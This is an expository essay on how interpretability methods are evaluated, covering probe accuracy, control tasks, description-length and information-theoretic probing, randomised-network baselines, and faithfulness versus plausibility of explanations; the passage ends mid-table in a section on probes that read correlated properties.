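# Do probing accuracy and human judgements show that an interpretability method explains a model?

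## What it means to explain a model, and the two measures

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is needed because people design how a neural network learns but do not choose what it learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, but it does not produce a description of how the resulting model works. An interpretability method supplies such a description, in a form such as highlighted words or a short text.

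Researchers commonly use one of two measures to show that a description of a model is right. They train a simple classifier to predict a concept from the network's internal activity and report its accuracy, or they show people the explanations and ask how good they are. The value of either score depends on what "explaining" means, which the field has not settled. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, but concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. In their account, people want explanations when they cannot fully write down their goals. For example, a lender can measure a loan model's accuracy but cannot list every way it might discriminate, so the lender asks to see the reasoning.

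### A network that classifies film reviews

Suppose a network takes a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. In one review from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of labelled sentences, the critic complains that a director has relied on the very technology he scorns, and calls the film "meandering inarticulate and ultimately disappointing". If the network returns 0.03, it has correctly classified the review as negative, and the question is how it did so.

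The network splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer then computes new lists from the ones it receives. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds an update to its input, roughly $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{update}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. The numbers $h_\ell$ that layer $\ell$ produces for a given input are called its activation. Researchers treat an activation as a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In the last step, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation and converts the result into a probability.

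A linear probe applies the same kind of simple last step somewhere else, to the activation at any layer and for any property a researcher cares to ask about. It has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights. For classification $g$ is the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one; for predicting a quantity, $g$ does nothing. To fit a probe, a researcher runs labelled reviews through the network, stores the activations, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ to predict the labels. The network itself stays frozen throughout. If the probe also predicts well on reviews held out from the fitting, the property is decodable at that layer. The property need not be the one the network was built to predict: Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a sentiment model whose activations a probe sorts by part of speech.

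Researchers report a probe's success as accuracy or as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, a probe might score three positive reviews at 2.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and two negative ones at 0.5 and −1.2. The positive review scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off above which a review is classified as positive. A cut-off of 0 gets four of the five reviews right, and a cut-off of 1 gets three.

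### Four explanations of the same network

A probe with two classes amounts to a single weight vector $w$, which is already a kind of explanation. It gives a direction in activation space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more positive the probe's output. "At layer 6 the network represents sentiment along $w$" is a general claim about the network that covers every review. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges et al., 2023) studies a sentiment direction of this kind.

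Someone who wants to understand a single verdict is more likely to see a heat map, which shades each word of the review by its supposed importance. The shading may come from attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each token when it combines them. It may also come from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change at each token. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), printed attention heat maps over the review quoted above. A reader would expect the darkest shading on "disappointing".

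A labelled feature from a sparse autoencoder takes more building. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large pool:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ are the features, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input. Training minimises $\lVert h - \sum_i z_i d_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, says that a small set of active features then "explains" the activation at each token. The SAE is not given concepts to find, so its features have no names. A person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label, which for the film classifier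 might be "complaints about pacing". *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a news-topic classifier with a feature that responds to sports statistics. The paper's tool displays the snippets that activate the feature and plots the feature's strength against the probability the classifier gives to each topic.

The last kind is a written rationale that anyone can read, such as "The review is negative because the writer found the film meandering and disappointing." It may come from the network itself, if the network can generate text, or from a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people.

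### Presence, use and understanding

Researchers offer all four as explanations of the model, but three different claims can stand behind that phrase.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about a property. Taken literally, this establishes very little, because processing cannot add information. A later layer contains at most as much information about the label $y$ as an earlier one: $I(y; h_{\ell+1}) \le I(y; h_\ell)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By that standard, no layer is better than the raw text of the review. Alain and Bengio (2016) argue in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the form of the information matters as well as its amount. They compare a photograph of a lion with an image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The file contains more information, but only the photograph would let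 someone recognise the danger in time to escape. A linear probe therefore tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover a property, which is narrower and more informative than testing whether the information is present at all.

Whether the network uses the information is another matter. Information counts as used if changing it inside the network changes what the network does, so the evidence has to come from intervention. In an ablation, a researcher removes something from the activations and measures the change in behaviour. To remove the direction $w$, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

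$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

A gentler variant, mean ablation, replaces an activation with its average over a dataset. Activation patching swaps in a value from another run. The researcher runs the network on a glowing review, saves the activation at some layer, runs it again on the disappointed review, and puts the saved activation in place of the new one. If $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the log-odds of "positive", the effect of the patch is

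$$M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{\text{patched}})).$$

If the verdict shifts towards positive, then the verdict depends on something in that activation. Patching only the component along $w$ tests only the direction the probe found.

The remaining claim is that someone who has the explanation understands the network. The natural way to check this is to test whether that person can now do something they could not do before. Barez and colleagues define one such check as the chance of correctly predicting the model's behaviour with the explanation minus the chance without it. How well an explanation supports such predictions is usually called simulatability.

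One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A probe might recover from the film classifier's activations whether a review mentions the director by name, because the name was in the text, even though the verdict would be the same without it. An SAE feature might shift the verdict strongly but activate on passages that no one can sum up in a phrase. Barez and colleagues allow that networks may have concepts for which people lack words. A reader may feel that the written rationale makes everything clear even though the generator that wrote it had no access to the classifier's computation.

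Authors have nonetheless moved freely between the claims. Belinkov found that they treated good probe scores as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, of the "readability" or "extractability" of its information, and at times of how the model performs its own task, often without defining the terms precisely. The last inference is especially risky because the probe is trained on the network's activations after the network has learned its task, and the probe's score is calculated without using the network's own output.

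### Faithfulness and plausibility

The same confusion arises, under different terms, with explanations that people read. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The gap is widest for written rationales. When a generator learns from explanations that people wrote, its training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, and nothing in the procedure connects that text to the classifier.

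Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. If it were unconvincing, it would do little harm, because nobody would rely on it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. The belief has legal consequences, and the more plausible the explanation, the less reason the judge has to doubt it.

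They conclude that no one should assess faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so they can't check the explanation against it and can only compare it with their own idea of how the task should be done. For example, a film-goer who sees "disappointing" highlighted in a review approves because they would have looked at that word too.

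They extend the warning to tests of whether explanations help people do a job, and they support it with an invented system. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

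Faithfulness is hard to test because no one can directly compare an explanation with a model's true reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg show that existing tests depend on assumptions. One is that two models which make the same predictions must reason alike, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. Another is that a model uses similar reasoning for similar inputs. Tests of heat maps depend on the assumptions that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and the first seems doubtful. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can match on every output while one relies on a robust rule and the other on a brittle shortcut.

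An explanation is also simpler than the computation it describes, so a critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to make diagnoses, and the experimenter checks whether they diagnose better or catch more errors. The baseline is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped.

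Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay people can take part. One format is binary forced choice, in which participants see two explanations and choose the better one. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. With the film classifier, for example, a participant might have to rewrite the disappointed review until the network classifies it as positive.

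Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as how few terms a model contains, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. Later authors have used the term more loosely. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, uses it for checks of how well an explanation reflects the model, which are closer to measuring faithfulness than to estimating human understanding.

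In this scheme, asking people to rate explanations is the simplest form of human-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe forced choice as a basic quantitative test of face validity. Measuring a probe's accuracy requires no people, but the accuracy alone cannot show whether it is a good stand-in for anything a user of the model would want.

Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlighter shows where they disagree with this scheme. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider success on the real task strong evidence because it directly tests what the system is for, and the highlighter would pass that test. Both positions are defensible if the goal is stated. The doctors' results show whether explanations help doctors, but finding out what the model computed requires other evidence.

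### How the two measures became common

Belinkov traces the first probing studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio, who worked on image classifiers, gave probes their name a year later. They likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without affecting what they measure, and used them to ask whether each part of the model contains any information about a given factor. This question mattered to linguists and language engineers. Older translation systems contained explicit grammatical components, but neural systems learned from pairs of sentences, and their builders didn't know how much syntax the systems had picked up. Researchers probed translation models, then sentence embeddings, then large pretrained language models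 such as Google's BERT, for properties ranging from tense to sentence length. Barez and colleagues say this work peaked between 2016 and 2019, and they still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing a network's representations.

Much of the appeal of probing accuracy and human ratings is that they are easy to obtain. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the fitting can't get stuck in a false optimum, and once the activations are stored, a researcher can probe every layer for any property that has labels. Ratings take longer to collect, but lay people can give them, so the experimenter doesn't need doctors or a hospital. The full application test is slow and specific to one use, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that researchers who study language models rarely run it for that reason. Probing accuracy and ratings also each give a single number,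 which lets an author rank methods. Barez and colleagues see the effect in current work, where authors often show that their explanations are understandable and pay less attention to whether they are faithful.

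## How a probe's accuracy is produced and what to compare it with

### Fitting and testing the probe

To probe the frozen film classifier for parts of speech, a researcher needs sentences whose words are already tagged as nouns, verbs and so on, and one stored activation per word. To probe for a property of a whole sentence, such as its sentiment, the researcher needs one vector per sentence, and gets it by either averaging the activations of all the tokens or taking the activation at the last one.

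The usual choice is a regularised logistic regression. This is a linear probe with a softmax output, which has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each tag $k$:

$$p(y=k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}.$$

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

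over the $n$ training words. The first term is the average log loss, which is large when the probe gives the correct tag a low probability. The second term penalises large weights and so discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. The researcher sets the strength of the penalty through $\lambda$.

The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out words for which the correct tag gets the highest probability. If one sentence from a review is in the training data and another is in the test data, the probe may score well by picking up the subject of the review. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem. The experimenters injected one of nine sentences into the activations of the language model OLMo 3 and fitted a nine-way logistic regression to identify the sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They used five-fold cross-validation,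 which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after fitting on the other four, and they kept all trials based on the same passage in the same part. Choosing $\lambda$ or the layer also requires separate data, because the best test score among, say, twelve layers is partly due to chance.

### What an accuracy of 87.8% means

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that yields a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Chance is a weak baseline for judging this. The Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of tagged English, has 45 part-of-speech tags, so a uniform guess is right about 2% of the time, but a probe doesn't need a trained network to beat that. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner, and a probe that can identify each word can learn this from the training sentences.

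Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that first gives each word a fixed vector and then adjusts the vectors for context in two further layers. A linear probe on the first context layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly. They then kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the context layers with an untrained network, and the same kind of probe reached 96.3%. ELMo's score is 95 points above chance but only 0.9 points above the untrained network's, so 87.8% would be a poor result on this task.

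Chance is therefore the wrong comparison whenever the property is easy to predict from the input, as it usually is with text. Belinkov lists several better comparisons from the literature. Some researchers compare the probe with always predicting the most frequent label, which at least accounts for unbalanced data. Others probe static word embeddings or a randomised version of the network. Human performance, or a dedicated model trained to predict the property directly from the text, can serve as a higher reference point that shows how much the probe's accuracy could improve.

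Recent work often adds a comparison with a classifier that doesn't use the network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one probe for moral distinctions to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least ten percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026) covers probes meant to detect whether a model's training included a benchmark's questions. These probes compare two sets of questions that may differ in style or subject, so the paper requires a comparison with the strongest possible classifier based on those surface differences. This kind of baseline would be high for sentiment in film reviews, because single words like "disappointing" are enough to classify many reviews.

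### Control tasks

Probing an untrained network shows how much a probe can get from the words, but not directly how much it can learn by rote. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, uses a camera to illustrate the problem. One can train an image classifier on a camera's pictures, but nobody would conclude that the camera had learned to classify images.

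Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this capacity for rote learning. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, the experimenter draws a tag at random and then uses that tag wherever the word occurs:

| | the | slow | film | drags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | adjective | noun | verb |
| Control tag | verb | noun | preposition | noun |

In "I liked the film", "film" is again a preposition and "the" is again a verb. The network cannot have learned these tags in training because the experimenter has only just made them up. They are regular, though, so a probe that can identify each word can memorise them. Its accuracy has a ceiling, namely the share of test words that also occurred in the training sentences, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

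$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons, small neural networks that pass the activation through one or more hidden layers before the final weighted sum. On ELMo's first context layer they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
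| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A second hidden layer of 1,000 units left the accuracy on real tags at 97.3% and brought the control accuracy to 93.2%. Compared with the linear probe, the large hidden layer adds 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on real tags and more than 21 points on control tags. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the perceptron with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the arbitrary rule (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

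Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its way through the real task, but not that it did. Some of the errors that Hewitt and Liang found fit that suspicion. The perceptron often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", and the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

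Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first context layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Earlier researchers had inferred from such differences in accuracy that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest instead that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe relies on it. With the perceptron, the second layer scored slightly below the untrained network on accuracy (97.0% against 97.1%) but above it on selectivity (8.8 against 1.6). Accuracy alone could suggest that training the second layer had added nothing.

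Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same label in every sentence. The best possible solver is therefore a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity chooses probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising a great deal about individual words.

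Another objection is that a probe's control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that gets its labels by prompting the language model itself. It scored 74.48% on the control task, about 20 points below its score on real tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the same design of perceptron had a control accuracy of about 95.5% on the untrained network and 88.2% on ELMo's second context layer, so selectivity is best read as a property of the probe and the activations together. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that the activations matter when they compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill.

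Control tasks remain in wide use, and Barez and colleagues present them as the baseline for probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tagging. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends the idea to probes that predict quantities by giving each short word sequence a random number in place of its true statistic. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. Unlike a word, a film review rarely appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising arbitrary labels for the training reviews does not help a probe label the test reviews.

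Outside word-level tasks, researchers usually shuffle labels instead, and the way they shuffle determines what the control can rule out. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies networks trained on small formal problems, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. When the experimenters swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, control probes for that problem stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This control would have detected a probe that relied only on a symbol's position in the string, but it could not detect memorisation in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because the shuffled labels followed no rule that carried over to new strings.

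*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position more precisely. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and success is more common for activations from early in the reasoning. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so a control probe can learn only the success rate at each position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

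### Counting the bits

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that separated real tags from arbitrary ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that makes the search unnecessary. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

If sender and recipient share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, the label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. A confident and correct prediction at 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, an even bet between two labels costs 1 bit, and a label to which the probe gave only 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. But the recipient does not have the probe at the start, so the total has to include the cost of conveying it. Voita and Titov do this in two ways. In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly, at a price that rises with their number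 and precision. In the online code, both sides train the same probe on the labels already sent and use it to compress the next block:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1, \dots, t_S$ mark the ends of the blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the weights of a probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples. The first block is sent uncompressed because there are no earlier examples to fit a probe to. In Voita and Titov's experiments, this block was 0.1% of the data, and the amount sent then roughly doubled at each step.

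Suppose the labels are the verdicts on 1,000 film reviews, positive or negative. Encoding them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. At one layer, a probe guesses at chance for the first 100 reviews and then gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9 on all the others, so the total is $100 + 900 \times 0.152$, or about 237 bits. At another layer, the probe guesses at chance for the first 500 reviews and then does equally well, for a total of about 576 bits. After training on all the data, the two probes might have the same accuracy, but the second has a longer code because it needed more reviews to reach it.

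Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control tags | Online code: real tags | Online code: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First context layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second context layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

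On the word vectors, the probe predicted arbitrary tags more accurately than real ones, but the arbitrary tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs. The probe was more accurate on arbitrary tags in eight of them, but the code for real tags was shorter in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse which of the two context layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

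The variational code gave similar totals and also showed how many bits described the probe and how many described the labels. Its training method removes units the probe does not need. On the first context layer, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer kept 55 and 35 inputs to its last two layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for arbitrary ones. Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's context layers, accuracy on a larger tagging dataset fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code grew by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

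A code length still means little on its own because it depends on the size of the dataset. Voita and Titov therefore also report how many times shorter it is than a code that treats all labels as equally likely (about 53 times, for real tags on the first context layer). In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out that the code length of a probe's weights depends on a prior, an advance assumption about which weights are likely. A researcher could pick a prior that favours a preferred kind of probe. The online code needs no explicit prior, but sender and recipient must still agree on the probe's design and how to train it.

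### Whether activations can contain more than the text

Control tasks and code lengths both assume that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the assumption. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information activations contain about a label, they argue, the natural quantity is mutual information, $I(y;h) = H(y) - H(y \mid h)$, the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe $q$ cannot do better than the true remaining uncertainty, so its average loss gives a lower bound:

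$$I(y;h) \;\ge\; H(y) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 q(y \mid h)\right].$$

A more accurate probe in this sense gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best probe available, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false choice, because the two do not differ in terms of information.

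They then follow the argument to a conclusion that undermines probing itself. Since processing cannot add information, the activations contain no more about the label than the sentence does, but they also contain no less. Activations are vectors of real numbers, and two different sentences will practically never produce identical ones, so in principle one could work backwards from the activations to the sentence. It follows that

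$$I(y;\text{activations}) = I(y;\text{sentence}).$$

This holds for any label and almost any network, even an untrained one. A perfect probe would therefore measure how fully a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a property of language, not of the network.

Real probes are imperfect, and Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that this matters. They trained the strongest probes they could on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText, a set of static word vectors. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Probes on fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and probes on BERT to 0.23, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 4.2% of the total uncertainty. A perfect probe could not do worse on BERT, because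 BERT's activations determine the word and hence its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the mapping from a finite training set. They acknowledge that a network may make information easier to extract and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly, but do not attempt a definition themselves.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. They start from intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted ones, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the code. For anyone else, decryption makes all the difference. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer is able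 to use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](y)\right].$$

The second expression is the lowest average loss any predictor in the family can achieve. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, the result is what a well-fitted linear probe estimates. Processing can increase this quantity, as decryption does, so a deep layer can contain more usable information than the raw text.

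Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply in *Conditional probing* that estimating mutual information was never the goal of probing. If every sentence were numbered and represented only by its number, the numbers would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, yet the activations are clearly more useful. Their conclusion seems right to the extent that people probe networks to learn what the networks have done with their input. It also means that a probe's result is always relative to a chosen family of predictors, which Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about how the network lays out the information.

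The choice of probe can decide the result. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final multiple-choice answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, while an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the text, reached 87.98%. An attention probe trained on random labels got only 28.24%, so the larger probe was not simply learning the task by itself. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations did not yet contain the answer. *Excess Separability* notes that a negative result shows only that a property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

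Using the simplest possible probe does not work either. *Pareto Probing* compares BERT with one-hot codes, which give each word its own slot in a long vector and encode only its identity. Very simple probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from one-hot codes than from BERT, because they can use little beyond word identity, and one-hot codes represent it in the plainest form. The paper recommends plotting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes. It also recommends harder tasks, since full grammatical parsing showed a wide gap between BERT and static word vectors that was not visible in tagging.

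Hewitt and colleagues deal with word identity in another way. The usual practice is to subtract the score of a baseline $B$, such as the static word vectors, from the score of the activations. But suppose a layer recorded a word's part of speech only where the word leaves it open, as with "love". It would score below the baseline even though it contained exactly what the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

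$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

The first probe receives the word vector joined to the activation, and the second receives the word vector joined to zeros. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, plain subtraction had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors fades, while the part that depends on context persists into much deeper layers. For sentiment and for names of people and places, conditional probing did not change the trend.

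### Testing against randomised networks

These comparisons leave open how large a difference must be to count. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) proposes a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The results of a standard analysis seemed to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods produce similar results when researchers apply them to networks with random weights. Their examples include sparse autoencoders, but probes are the simplest case.

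The test repeats the whole probing procedure on $B$ randomised networks. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}$ its score on randomised network $b$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{I}\{T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or 0.04, and if ten do, it is 0.11. The test is valid for any number of random networks, and 20 are enough to get below the customary threshold of 0.05.

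Méloux and colleagues probed BERT for sentiment, using the average activation of each of 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The probe was far more accurate than random guessing at every layer. They also compared its accuracy with that of probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. The difference was not statistically significant at any layer, although BERT's advantage grew in the later layers.

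It may seem strange that a network with random weights can "know" whether a review is positive, but the averaging explains much of it. A linear probe on the average of $m$ token vectors computes

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} h_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} w \cdot h_t,$$

which amounts to giving each token a score and averaging the scores. In an untrained network every word starts out with a random vector, but it is the same vector each time the word occurs. The probe can therefore learn a low score for "disappointing" and a high one for "superb". Since each layer adds its update to what it receives, random layers blur these vectors without erasing them. The probe becomes a word-counting classifier, and the labels it trains on supply all its knowledge of sentiment.

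In the second experiment, on part-of-speech tags for 500 sentences, the middle layers of BERT scored significantly above the randomised networks and the other layers did not. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack the information. A probe can still decode the tags there, because much of the information is linearly available from the token embeddings, the vectors with which the network starts, and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures how much the trained network adds to that, and with samples of this size it could miss a modest addition.

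The third experiment re-examined the well-known claim that language models form a map of the world. An earlier study had used linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. Méloux and colleagues repeated this with Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for. This time they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores, far more than chance would produce.

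The trained layers do contribute to the map, but much of what the probe decodes was already in the embeddings. That finding depended on which weights the experimenters randomised. If they had also reset the embeddings, as they did with BERT, the baseline would have lost the geographic information the embeddings had gained in training, and the experimenters would probably have attributed all of that information to the final layers. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which randomisation they used. For example, resetting a single block of layers tests what that block adds, while comparing the finished model with a partly trained copy shows what later training contributed.

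## Probes that read a correlated property instead

A probe can score much higher on a trained network than on a randomised one and still measure something other than the property it is meant to measure. For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict sentiment about the service in restaurant reviews, using reviews in which good service usually goes with good food. The probe could then score well by detecting sentiment about the service, the food or both. Food sentiment is a nuisance attribute, meaning one that is distinct from the target but correlated with it in the data.

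A small example from Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy cannot settle the matter. Let $T$ be 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. One probe outputs $s_1 = T$ and another outputs $s_2 = T + \tfrac{1}{2}N$:

| Service | Food | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
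| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

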